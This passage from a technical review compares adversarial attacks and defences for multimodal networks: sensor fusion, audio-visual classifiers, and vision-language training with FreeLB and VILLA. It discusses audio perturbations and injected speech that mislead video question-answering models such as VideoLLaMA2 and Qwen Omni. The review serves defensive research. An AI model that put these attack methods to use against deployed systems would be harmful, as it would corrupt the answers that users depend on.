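| Odd-one-out | 82.0 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| End-to-end adversarial training | 61.2 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| Oracle | – | 78.6 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a gain of over 20 points on clean data for a small loss of robustness. But the adversarially trained network was more accurate under attack than on clean data. This can't happen under the strongest attack, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most its clean accuracy of 61.2%. Perhaps it was trained only on attacked inputs and learned to use traces that the attack leaves in them. Whatever the cause, it is a poor example of end-to-end training. A fairer comparison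 would use a network trained end to end with clean examples in every update, as in Algorithm 1.

The claim that clean performance does not suffer is mostly true. It holds on EPIC-Kitchens and CMU-MOSI, but on KITTI, precision for cars was 3.0 points lower than with the better undefended network, and it also fell for pedestrians and cyclists. In a follow-up on three splits of the validation data, Yang and colleagues measured 92.8 ± 1.3 for cars without the defence and 91.3 ± 2.7 with it, and they call the difference insignificant. Those standard deviations include variation in how hard the splits are, which affects both networks alike, so comparing the networks within each split would be a more sensitive test. The loss is small compared with the gain of more than 70 points under attack.

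The share of the network that needs robust training also varies by dataset. On KITTI, the trained part has 6.8 million parameters and the frozen encoders have 201.1 million, so training on attacked data updates only 3.3% of the model. On CMU-MOSI, the figures are 12.3 million and 253.4 million. On EPIC-Kitchens, however, the trained part has 57.9 million parameters and the encoders have only 30.8 million, so training only the fusion layers still means training about two-thirds of the network. Freezing the encoders also doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate the attacks, because their gradients must still pass through the attacked source's encoder.

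### Why the method needs a third source

All these experiments used three sources, and Yang and colleagues limit their conclusions to three or more. The odd-one-out network compares the sources with each other. For example, if the camera and the stereo map show a truck but the lidar shows an empty road, the lidar is the odd one out.

With only a camera and a lidar, the earlier conflict returns, because either source could be the one under attack. If both cases are equally common and produce the same features, the odd-one-out network can do no better than give each source a probability of one half. The fusion layer then averages a network that sees only the truck with one that sees only the empty road.

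With two sources, the odd-one-out network could do better if attacked features looked unnatural on their own, because it could then recognise them without comparing sources. That would be a weaker defence, because an attacker who knows about it can search for a perturbation whose features look normal. A third source removes the ambiguity about which source was attacked only if it shares information with the others. Most camera and lidar detectors would therefore need radar, a second lidar or an independent camera with an overlapping view to use this method.

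### Does ordinary fusion resist attacks at all?

Yang and colleagues report that, on the harder tasks, an undefended fusion network is hardly better under attack than a single-source network. *Safety in Embodied AI* and other surveys often treat redundancy between sources as useful for defence. An experiment by Wang and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* supports this view, finding that fusion made detectors both more accurate and more robust to single-source attacks. Both studies concern 2D object detection in street scenes, but they differ in almost every other way.

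| | KITTI experiment (Yang) | Waymo experiment (Wang) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Image, lidar depth map, stereo depth map | Image, lidar |
| Fusion | Features from encoders trained separately beforehand | Early and late versions of YOLOv4, trained from scratch |
| Image attack | Up to 16 brightness levels out of 256 | A range of budgets, with 2 levels used for adversarial training |
| Lidar attack | Changes values in the depth map | Moves the points, then recomputes the map |
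| Loss under attack | Object and class confidence, box position | Box position |

The budgets probably explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues note that all their models did very badly under full-image attacks with large budgets, so the advantage of fusion appeared only when the attack was weaker. In the KITTI experiment, the attack was strong enough to bring most scores close to zero, which would hide any difference between the networks.

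The lidar attacks differ even more. Wang and colleagues used shifts of 0.3 metres for adversarial training, and the conversion to a depth map smoothed out part of each shift. A change of 16/256 to a depth map is a sixteenth of its range, or five metres if the map covered 80 metres. Such a change can also alter places where the lidar recorded no point.

In the Waymo experiment, the fusion detectors scored higher under attack than the single-sensor ones partly because they were more accurate to begin with. Their clean scores were 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the image alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. The clearest additional benefit was for early fusion under full-image attacks. When the attack could change only the pixels inside the cars' boxes, early and late fusion scored almost the same.

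The two groups also disagree about where to fuse. Early fusion was more robust on Waymo before adversarial training. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary tests on UCF101, where they treated several frames of one video as separate sources and attacked a single frame. With five frames, accuracy under attack was 22.5% for early fusion and 67.0% for late fusion, which averages the outputs from the individual frames. The late-fusion network scored 73.5% on clean frames, so the attack lowered its accuracy by only 6.5 points, even without any defence.

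That result qualifies their main finding, because it shows that plain averaging can withstand an attack on one of five nearly identical sources, even though it failed with three different ones in the main experiments. With two frames, late fusion fell from 72.4% to 46.9%, so the number of copies matters. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to attack single-source and fusion versions of the same detector over the same range of attack budgets. For now, the evidence suggests that fusion gives some protection against small perturbations but little against large ones.

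### How well has the defence held up?

Yang and colleagues also tried attacks other than PGD on the whole network. In a transfer attack, they computed the perturbation on a single-source classifier that used the same pretrained encoder, without any knowledge of the fusion layers. This reduced ordinary concatenation to 0.4% accuracy or less on EPIC-Kitchens actions. The three defended networks scored between 21.1% and 27.1%, so the odd-one-out design has a clear advantage only against attackers who know the defence. The odd-one-out design also kept 20.8% to 23.5% accuracy when the attack changed the encoders' features directly.

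The attacks with full knowledge did more damage than the transfer attacks, which is reassuring because the reverse would suggest that the defence merely hides useful gradients. But the main attack took only ten steps and aimed only to raise the task loss. A stronger attack might first make the odd-one-out network less likely to flag the attacked source and then change the prediction, or optimise both goals together. Tramèr and colleagues broke many published defences with attacks tailored in this way.

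Searches of arXiv found no independent test of this kind, though one may have appeared elsewhere. *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning System* (2024) describes this type of fusion strategy as a way to improve single-source robustness but does not test it. Zhang and colleagues attacked single sources on CMU-MOSEI, a larger relative of CMU-MOSI, but compared only adversarial training methods. The more recent review *Safety in Embodied AI* mentions protecting the fusion step differently, by cleaning each source separately before the network combines them.

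Frozen encoders have since been used in systems without fusion. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* trains a small extra network on top of each frozen UniBind encoder, using attacked inputs generated in advance. On ordinary images from ImageNet, the best version raised accuracy under the largest attack from 0.3% to only 5.25%. With no second source to rely on, a small network could do little with badly corrupted features. The paper lists this dependence on frozen encoders as a limitation.

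Some of its other results look much better but are hard to believe. On thermal images, one version scored 74.5% on clean data, 93.0% under the smallest attack and 98.6% under the largest. Accuracy should fall as the attack budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. The attacks may have targeted the original encoder, and the extra network could have learned to detect the traces they leave. If so, an attack recomputed against the full system might remove most of the gain.

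## How are audio-visual models trained against attacks on sound or image?

The input to an audio-visual network usually covers several seconds, so attacking all of it at every training step takes a lot of computation. Neighbouring moments in a clip are much alike, so a perturbation computed on some of them may also work on the rest. One recent adversarial training method uses this to save time. Two earlier defences avoid training on attacked clips.

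### What counts as a small change to a sound?

An attacker can alter the waveform, which records sound pressure thousands of times a second, or a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time. Tian and Xu attack the waveform. Their network receives six seconds of sound, or 66,150 samples, and one video frame from the middle of the clip. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022), Li, Qu and colleagues attack mel filter-bank features, a spectrogram whose frequency bands roughly follow human hearing. A loudspeaker could play an altered waveform, but an altered spectrogram may not match any real sound, because its overlapping time windows share samples.

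These choices affect which source looks weaker. Three groups attacked undefended networks on Kinetics-Sounds, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Study | Budget for each source | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | 0.06 per value | 72.42 | 11.18 | 9.63 |
| Li and colleagues | Total length 0.1 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 6.6 |
| Zequn Yang and colleagues | Total length 1 | 64.3 | 11.0 | 61.6 |

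The two sources look about equally weak in the first row, but video looks far weaker in the second and sound far weaker in the third. The studies also use different networks and versions of the dataset, but the difference in attack budgets alone could explain much of this disagreement. With 66,150 values, a limit of 0.06 per value allows a perturbation with a total length of up to 15.4, compared with 0.1 and 1 in the other two studies.

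### An attack designed for clips

Sound and image usually come from the same event, and a network can learn to expect them to match. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) describes an attack that targets this match as well as the similarity between moments. The attack perturbs both sources to maximise

$$L_{\text{cls}} - \lambda_1 L_R - \lambda_2 L_M,$$

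where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss and the $\lambda$'s are weights. For each source, $L_R$ measures how much the average feature value varies over time. Keeping it low steers the attack towards features that persist throughout the clip. $L_M$ is the cosine similarity between the sound and video features, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering it makes the sources disagree.

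One study tested how much of a clip a network needs by masking some of the time steps. With less than 20% masked, the network still classified at least half the clips correctly. Masking also made attacks more effective against other networks. Perturbations computed on one network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fooled seven others 31.7% of the time, and computing them on several masked copies of each clip raised this rate by up to 13.8 percentage points.

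The evidence for the misalignment term is weaker. Among four standard attacks, those that fooled other networks more often also left the sound and video features less similar. But a stronger attack might reduce the similarity as a side effect, so this correlation doesn't show that the lower similarity causes the errors.

### Attacking a sample of each clip

Training on the full attack would be slow, so the method computes it on only part of each clip:

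1. Divide the clip into segments.
2. Choose a random share of the video frames and sound in each segment.
3. Compute one video perturbation and one sound perturbation that work across the chosen parts.
4. Apply them to the whole segment.
5. Update the network on the attacked clip.

Suppose a clip has 80 frames split into four segments. With a 15% share, the attack uses three frames from each segment, or 12 in all, but it alters all 80.

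The method also varies the training difficulty in cycles to keep the network from overfitting to one attack setting. Within each cycle, it increases the share of the input sampled, the share of fusion-layer neurons switched off and the number of attack steps. In a test on one network, holding both shares at 20% improved the defence rate by 3.8 points over ordinary adversarial training. Varying them between 5% and 20% improved it by as much as 1.4 points more.

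The next table shows how the sampled share affects training time. The defence rate appears to be the percentage of attacked clips that the network still classifies correctly.

| Share sampled | Defence rate | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.1 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 75.4 | 9.3 |
| 15% | 81.5 | 17.8 |
| 20% | 82.0 | 18.9 |
| 30% | 82.9 | 26.4 |
| 40% | 83.0 | 34.2 |

The researchers recommend 15%, since raising the share to 40% nearly doubles the training time and adds another 1.5 points. They don't report the training time for attacking whole clips or for ordinary adversarial training, so the table doesn't show how much time the method saves over either.

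The experiments compared defences on eight networks, which used different encoders and fused their outputs by either addition or concatenation. The baselines included ten-step PGD training, CRMT with adversarial training, mixup and a version of Tian and Xu's defence. On Kinetics-Sounds, the new method beat the runner-up, CRMT with adversarial training, by an average of 2.28 points. On MIT-MUSIC, a set of instrument recordings that Tian and Xu also used, the lead was 2.2 points.

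This small lead may partly come from the choice of test. The researchers tested every defence with their own attack, which their method had also used in training, while the PGD baseline had trained on a different one. They do not report clean accuracy for the defended networks. They also do not report separate results for attacks on sound and on video, so it is unknown whether this joint training protects both sources or mainly one. In Zequn Yang and colleagues' experiments, the older method MMAT helped far more against sound attacks than against video attacks.

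### Tian and Xu's defence

Tian and Xu change the features instead of training on attacked clips. Their first change adds the cosine similarity between the sound features $f_a$ and the video features $f_v$ to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{f_a \cdot f_v}{\|f_a\|_2\,\|f_v\|_2},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. Training therefore pushes the two sources' features apart. This may seem odd for sources that record the same event, but Tian and Xu argue that forcing them to match would discard information that only one source has. They also expect each class to form a tighter cluster within each source, which makes it harder for a small perturbation to move a clip into another class.

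The second change is a memory bank $M$ of features from clean training clips. At test time, the defence approximates the possibly attacked features $f$ with a combination of a few stored ones, by solving

$$\min_\alpha\; \|f - M\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1.$$

A defense might, for example, rebuild the features of an attacked guitar recording from those of two clean guitar recordings and drop whatever can't be rebuilt from them. The network then uses the average of the rebuilt and original features, because the reconstruction is imperfect too.

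The two changes help against different attacks. Under one-step attacks on the instrument recordings, separating the features raised accuracy from 51.92% to 70.19% under sound attacks but by only one point under video attacks. The memory bank alone added about two points under sound attacks and five under video attacks. With both changes, accuracy was 73.08% under sound attacks and 53.85% under video attacks.

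Tian and Xu also used a stronger attack, the momentum iterative method, which takes ten steps and smooths the gradient from one step to the next. The table shows accuracy in per cent. AVE is a dataset of 4,143 videos showing 28 types of event.

| Dataset and defence | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC, none | 88.46 | 20.19 | 16.35 | 0.00 |
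| MIT-MUSIC, full defence | 90.38 | 64.42 | 27.88 | 18.27 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, none | 72.42 | 11.18 | 9.63 | 0.32 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, full defence | 71.33 | 44.72 | 16.04 | 9.99 |
| AVE, none | 70.40 | 15.17 | 10.20 | 0.25 |
| AVE, full defence | 71.39 | 52.99 | 14.43 | 11.44 |

The defence helped in every attacked case and hardly changed clean accuracy. Accuracy rose by 34 to 44 percentage points under sound attacks, but only 4 to 12 under video attacks. Greater reliance on video could explain part of this difference, but not all, since accuracy under video attacks also rose. The instrument test set has only 104 videos, so each one changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

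Tian and Xu solve the memory-bank problem with a differentiable algorithm, so an attacker could compute gradients through it. They don't say whether their own attacks did this. If not, an adaptive attack could be considerably more effective.

The fusion layer affects robustness even without a defence. When Tian and Xu attacked both sources in one step, a network that concatenated the features kept 15.38% accuracy, while one that added them kept 3.85%. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* also found concatenation more robust. Addition mixes the two sources before they reach the classifier, which then can't weight them separately.

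### Mixup as a cheaper substitute

Mixup trains on blends of two examples. Li and colleagues blend the sound, the video and the labels of clips $i$ and $j$ in the same proportion $\alpha$:

$$\tilde x_A = \alpha x_{A,i} + (1-\alpha)x_{A,j}, \qquad \tilde x_V = \alpha x_{V,i} + (1-\alpha)x_{V,j}, \qquad \tilde y = \alpha y_i + (1-\alpha)y_j.$$

A blend of 70% siren and 30% pig has the label "0.7 siren, 0.3 pig". Training on such blends makes the prediction change more gradually between classes, so a small perturbation should have less effect.

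Li and colleagues blend only clips from certain classes. To choose these classes, they mix the features of two clips from the same class and count how often the classifier still recognises that class. A class qualifies if the classifier recognises it less than half the time and its examples are packed densely enough in feature space.

Mixup was tested on AudioSet, which has about two million ten-second clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound event. The table gives mean average precision, with 20-step PGD as the attack.

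| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.427 | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.182 |
| Mixup | 0.424 | – | – | 0.234 |
| Adversarial training | 0.397 | – | – | 0.199 |

Mixup did better than adversarial training on both clean and attacked clips, but adversarial training was a weak baseline because it improved the attacked score by only 0.017. By another measure, the area under the curve of true against false positives, adversarial training did slightly better under attack (0.900 against 0.891). The size of the attack is uncertain because the paper gives a budget of 0.1, while Li and colleagues' slides give 0.3.

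On Kinetics-Sounds, mixup raised accuracy under attacks on both sources from 5.0% to 15.2% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. Li and colleagues did not run adversarial training on this dataset, and they did not test mixup against single-source attacks on either dataset.

Mixup takes little compute because it needs no attacks during training, but it is unclear whether it can replace adversarial training. In the later comparison on eight networks, methods that trained on attacked clips outperformed the others by 10.9 points. The others included mixup and the version of Tian and Xu's defence tested there.

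### Do the results extend to large models?

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked the sound input of three models that answer questions about videos: VideoLLaMA2, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. They left the video and the question unchanged. They optimised one ten-second audio perturbation to work on many clips and repeated it when a clip was longer.

The next table compares attacks on different parts of VideoLLaMA2, using some of the results on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. An attack succeeds on a question if the model answers correctly without the attack but wrongly with it. The last column converts the reported signal-to-noise ratio into the energy of the perturbation relative to the original sound.

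| What the attack targets | Success rate | Relative energy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 10.27% | 14 |
| Features from the sound encoder | 89.12% | 1.5 |
| Attention paid to the sound | 56.21% | 0.9 |
| All six targets combined | 96.03% | 4.2 |

The combined attack cut accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, far below chance, so the attacked sound pushed the model toward wrong answers as well as removing information. Like the smaller fusion networks, the model could not fall back on the intact video.

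The successful perturbations were about as loud as the original sound or louder, although Hussain and colleagues describe some of these perturbations as subtle. The limits on how much each waveform value could change ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, at least five times Tian and Xu's. Loudness alone doesn't explain the damage, since the loudest perturbation in the table had the lowest success rate.

The evidence for the two Qwen models is much weaker. Hussain and colleagues report success rates on them only for the attack on the correct answer's probability. It succeeded 5.10% and 4.40% of the time, even when they optimised it against the model under test. Perturbations made for one model seldom fooled another, but this test used the same weak attack. By contrast, *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* reports that perturbations of sound and video,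 computed on a group of small classifiers, fooled VideoLLaMA2 on 74 of 100 clips, but it gives no error rate for those clips without the attack.

Hussain and colleagues tested no defences. The closest method to adversarial training for such models uses misleading content instead of optimised perturbations. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes attacks in which speech added to a video's soundtrack names a wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on AudioSet videos with such speech added, but kept the correct sound labels. The attack's success rate on 1,585 questions fell from 60.6% to 52.0%, and accuracy under attack rose from 24.1% to 28.1%. Fine-tuning on clean videos also helped, though less, so only part of this modest gain comes from training on the misleading speech.

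*AnchorPrompt* (2026) takes a lighter approach for models that process sound and text. It uses clean and perturbed examples to train a soft prompt, a short sequence of numerical vectors that the model processes along with its input. The prompt raised accuracy under adversarial text and audio injections for every combination of model and benchmark. Accuracy on clean inputs rose in six of the nine combinations and fell by at most 1.2 points in the others.

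The soft prompt enters the model after the sound has been encoded, so it can't stop an attack from corrupting the encoder's features. In Hussain and colleagues' tests, attacks on those features did more damage than attacks on any other single target. Adversarial training of the sound encoder would address that weakness directly. It might also take little enough compute to be practical, because an attack on the encoder's features can be computed without running the language model.

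## What does perturbing embeddings achieve in vision-language training?

Gradient attacks change an input in small steps. This works for pixels and sound but not for words, which come from a fixed vocabulary with nothing between "big" and "large". Several training methods for image-and-text networks therefore perturb the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. This often raises clean accuracy, whereas training on attacked pixels usually lowers it. There is much less evidence that perturbing embeddings protects against attacks.

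### Small steps between words

Suppose each embedding has two values, with "big" at (0.5, 0.1) and "large" at (0.9, 0.4). A perturbation of length 0.1 could move "big" to (0.58, 0.16). Training can use gradients to find the most harmful point at that distance, but no sentence would produce that point.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) had another reason to perturb embeddings instead of words in *FreeLB*, which is that replacing a word can change the correct answer. Because a word's meaning depends on its context, they saw no clear way to rule this out without human checks. They assumed that a small enough change to the embeddings would preserve the meaning.

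They also describe their attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits the text, because it can reach embeddings that no text produces. That attacker is stronger only within the perturbation budget. Replacing "big" with "large" moves the embedding by 0.5, so a network trained with a budget of 0.1 has not been trained on a change of that size, even though the two words mean nearly the same.

### How FreeLB works

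FreeLB fine-tunes text-only language models. Let $X$ be the embeddings of a sentence and $g(\delta_t)$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the current perturbation $\delta_t$. Each attack step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right).$$

This is PGD with a limit on the total length of the perturbation. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, the step is (0.06, 0.08), whereas the sign version would move both values by 0.1.

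The backward pass that computes $g$ can also supply the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Ordinary PGD training uses the weight gradient only at the final perturbation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all $K$ passes and then updates the weights once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate. The free adversarial training that Tu and colleagues used for their detector instead updates the weights as the attack proceeds, so each new step starts from a perturbation computed for older weights.

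With $K=3$, FreeLB trains on a random starting perturbation and on the perturbations reached after one and two attack steps. It computes a third step but never trains on the result, so the training attack is weaker than a full three-step attack.

FreeLB raised the overall score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large, a stronger model.

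### VILLA extends the method to images and text

*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces VILLA, an extension of this method, and applies it mainly to UNITER, a network that answers questions about pictures and performs similar tasks. An object detector with fixed weights finds regions in the picture and computes features for each. UNITER joins these features and the word embeddings in one sequence, and a transformer lets every region and word influence the others.

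During pretraining, UNITER learns from pictures with captions, for instance by predicting hidden words or judging whether a picture and a text belong together. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a particular task. VILLA can add adversarial perturbations to the features in both stages, but never to the image and the text in the same pass.

Let $z_1$ be the region features, $z_2$ the word embeddings and $p$ the prediction from clean features. The loss is

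$$\ell = L(p, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(p_i, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} D(p_i, p)\Big],$$

where $p_i = f(z_i+\delta_i,\, z_{-i})$ is the prediction after perturbing source $i$. VILLA is therefore summed single-source training with a clean loss and an extra term that keeps clean and perturbed predictions close. The distance between two predictions is

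$$D(p_i,p) = \mathrm{KL}(p_i\|p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|p_i),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

The extra term also responds to changes in the probabilities of wrong answers. Suppose that, without a perturbation, the network gives the correct answer, "red", a probability of 0.6, "orange" 0.3 and "blue" 0.1. If a perturbation swaps the probabilities of "orange" and "blue", the ordinary loss stays at 0.51, but $D$ rises from 0 to 0.44.

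One training step with three attack steps works as follows:

1. Draw a small random perturbation for the region features and another for the word embeddings.
2. Make three predictions: one from clean features, one with only the image features perturbed and one with only the word embeddings perturbed.
3. Compute the full loss and add a third of its weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move each perturbation a fixed distance in the direction that increases its own attacked loss and $D$. If it now exceeds the budget, scale it back.
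5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice more, then update the weights once with the total.

The formula allows a different worst perturbation for each maximum. To save computation, the algorithm uses one perturbation per source for both.

### Gains on clean data

The table compares UNITER with and without VILLA, for both the 12-layer base model and the 24-layer large model. All scores are percentages on unperturbed test data.

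| Task | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| VQA: answer a question about a picture | 72.91 → 73.67 | 74.02 → 74.87 |
| VCR: choose an answer and its justification | 58.2 → 60.6 | 62.8 → 65.7 |
| NLVR²: judge a sentence about two pictures | 77.85 → 79.30 | 79.98 → 81.47 |
| SNLI-VE: judge whether a picture supports a sentence | 78.28 → 79.03 | 79.38 → 80.02 |
| Flickr30k: rank the correct picture first for a caption | 72.52 → 74.74 | 75.56 → 76.26 |

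The gains are small but appear on every task. They are largest on VCR, where both the answer and the justification must be correct.

Gan and colleagues also varied the perturbed source, the training stage and the loss. They ran these tests on VQA's development test set and VCR's validation set, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

| Training | VQA, base | VCR, base | VQA, large | VCR, large |
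|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.70 | 57.31 | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| VILLA, text perturbed only | 73.50 | 59.67 | 74.55 | 64.63 |
| VILLA, image perturbed only | 73.50 | 59.68 | 74.46 | 64.51 |
| VILLA, both sources | 73.59 | 59.75 | 74.69 | 65.18 |
| VILLA in pretraining only | 73.03 | 57.82 | 74.05 | 62.99 |
| VILLA in fine-tuning only | 73.29 | 59.08 | 74.48 | 64.00 |
| FreeLB in fine-tuning only | 72.82 | 58.73 | 73.87 | 63.24 |

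Perturbing either source alone gave about 90% or more of the full gain in the base network. If the benefit came from repairing a weakness in one branch, the choice of source should matter more, so the nearly equal results suggest a general effect on training. These tests included no attacks, so they don't show whether robustness transfers between sources.

Adversarial training helped more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Across all the base network's tasks, VILLA raised the average score by 0.51 points when used only in pretraining, 0.82 when used only in fine-tuning and 1.15 when used in both. For the large network, Gan and colleagues report average gains of 1.48 points from pretraining alone and 2.21 from fine-tuning alone, but they miscalculated the baseline average. The baseline's four scores average 73.32, not 72.32, so the gains are 0.48 and 1.21.

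The term that keeps predictions on clean and perturbed inputs close accounts for most of the gain on VQA. Without it, FreeLB raised the base network's score by only 0.12 points and the large network's by 0.05. On VCR, FreeLB alone produced more than half of the fine-tuning gain.

Differences of a tenth or two may be noise. Elsewhere, the paper reports 59.30 rather than 59.08 on VCR for the base network with adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.32 rather than 74.48 on VQA for the large one. The comparison also matches the number of weight updates but not the amount of computation. VILLA does several times more computation per update, which might account for part of the gain.

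### Is it regularisation?

Gan and colleagues attribute the higher clean accuracy to regularisation, meaning that the perturbations make it harder for a large network to memorise a limited training set. Their best evidence comes from LXMERT, a network that processes the image and text separately before combining them. With adversarial fine-tuning, LXMERT's accuracy fell on the training data but rose on validation data, as expected if it memorised less. Its VQA test score rose from 72.52 to 73.18.

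Training on attacked pixels can lower accuracy by making a classifier stop using useful patterns that an attacker could easily reverse. Chen Zhu and colleagues cite accuracy drops of up to 10% on CIFAR10 and 15% on ImageNet. VILLA avoids much of this problem because its object detector never trains on attacked images and so keeps the pixel patterns it already uses. Every update also includes the loss on clean inputs.

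For VQA, VILLA's attack steps are also tiny, each moving the features a total distance of 0.001. Since the algorithm trains on at most two completed steps, the attack moves the features no more than 0.002 from their random start. Such a small change should barely reduce clean accuracy, but it also does little to train the network against large changes. The steps for VCR were longer, at 0.01 for the base network and 0.1 for the large one.

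If limited data fully explained FreeLB's gains, they should be largest on small datasets. FreeLB improved RoBERTa-large by 3.6 points on CoLA (8,500 training examples) and only 0.4 on MNLI (393,000), but also only 0.5 on STS-B (7,000). These results are weak evidence either way because the tasks differ in difficulty and scoring.

A related explanation is that training improves accuracy by making the network less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. Chen Zhu and colleagues measured this sensitivity with a 2,000-step PGD attack on the embeddings. The table gives the median rise in loss, in ten-thousandths, followed by the score on clean development data.

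| Training | RTE: rise, score | CoLA: rise, score | MRPC: rise, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.1, 86.69 | 6.1, 69.91 | 102, 91.67 |
| PGD | 4.7, 87.41 | 128.2, 70.84 | 57, 91.17 |
| FreeLB | 3.0, 89.21 | 1.4, 71.40 | 36, 91.17 |

The model trained with FreeLB was the least sensitive on all three tasks, but lower sensitivity did not always come with a higher score. On CoLA, the model trained with PGD was 21 times as sensitive as the one trained ordinarily, yet it scored nearly a point higher. On MRPC, both kinds of adversarial training reduced sensitivity and slightly lowered the score.

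### Does the noise have to be adversarial?

Random noise might work as well as an attack if any disturbance can regularise a network. Li, Gan and Liu (2020) compared the two using UNITER-base in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*. Their method, MANGO, trains a small second network to produce harmful noise for the embeddings. It also masks random image regions and inserts mask symbols into the text, but the table leaves out this masking.

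| Noise in training | Reworded questions | Logical combinations | Similar questions, different answers | Edited images: changed answers | Shifted answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Image, random | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Image, adversarial | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Text, random | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
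| Text, adversarial | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |

Higher scores are better in every column except edited images, where lower is better. Adversarial noise beat random noise in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was text noise on similar questions with different answers, though Li, Gan and Liu call the improvement universal. Adversarial text noise also did worse than no noise on two of the five tests.

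The two kinds of noise differed in size as well as direction. The adversarial noise had length 1, while the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 for each value. If a word embedding has 768 values, as the network's hidden layers do, the random noise has a length of about 14. Random noise may therefore have done worse partly because it was much larger, and a fair test would give both kinds the same length.

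On some tests, random masking helped more than adversarial noise. With text noise, it raised the score on similar questions from 52.95 to 56.54. Li, Gan and Liu attribute much of this gain to longer questions in the test set, since inserting mask symbols also lengthens the training questions.

### Real changes to questions and pictures

Li, Gan and Liu also tested VILLA on existing datasets of questions reworded by people and pictures with objects edited out. These datasets were not made by attacking UNITER or VILLA. They state that they did not study adversarial robustness, because no adversarial benchmark was available. The table shows UNITER's scores, then VILLA's.

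| Test | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions, accuracy | 64.56 → 65.35 | 67.64 → 68.16 |
| Similar questions, different answers, accuracy | 50.00 → 56.17 | 55.95 → 58.29 |
| Irrelevant object removed, changed answers | 8.47 → 7.07 | 8.20 → 6.70 |
| Counting in edited pictures, inconsistent answers | 40.67 → 38.28 | 36.66 → 37.55 |
| Shifted answer frequencies, accuracy | 46.93 → 46.39 | 50.98 → 49.10 |

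VILLA improved accuracy on ordinary questions by 0.89 points for the base network and 0.87 for the large one, and its gain on reworded questions was no larger. It had become better at answering questions in general but showed little sign of special resistance to rewording. The edited pictures are better evidence of stability, because removing an irrelevant object changed about a sixth fewer of VILLA's answers. However, VILLA did worse than UNITER when answers that were common in training became rare in the test.

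Questions that people write to make a network fail are closer to real attacks than perturbed embeddings are. For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked workers to write questions that the network MoViE+MCAN would answer incorrectly. Other workers checked the questions and supplied the correct answers. The resulting dataset, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions.

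| Network | Ordinary VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| UNITER, base | 71.87 | 25.16 |
| VILLA, base | 70.94 | 25.14 |
| UNITER, large | 73.57 | 26.94 |
| VILLA, large | 72.29 | 25.79 |
| Most common answer for the question type | – | 27.39 |

Embedding perturbations gave no visible protection in this experiment. Sheng and colleagues suggest that VILLA may resist computed attacks but is less robust to human ones. The scores support only the weaker claim that VILLA was no more robust than UNITER, because it was also less accurate on ordinary questions. Under attack, both networks kept roughly 35% to 37% of their ordinary score. The human attacks also differ from small perturbations, since each question is new and many require skills such as reading text in the picture.

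In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) had workers attack UNITER and LXMERT with questions over three rounds, and retrained the networks after each of the first two. This was a slow version of adversarial training with human attackers. Adding the first round's questions to the training data raised UNITER-base's score on that round's test from 17.91 to 22.94, but its score on the second round's test fell from 18.55 to 17.36.

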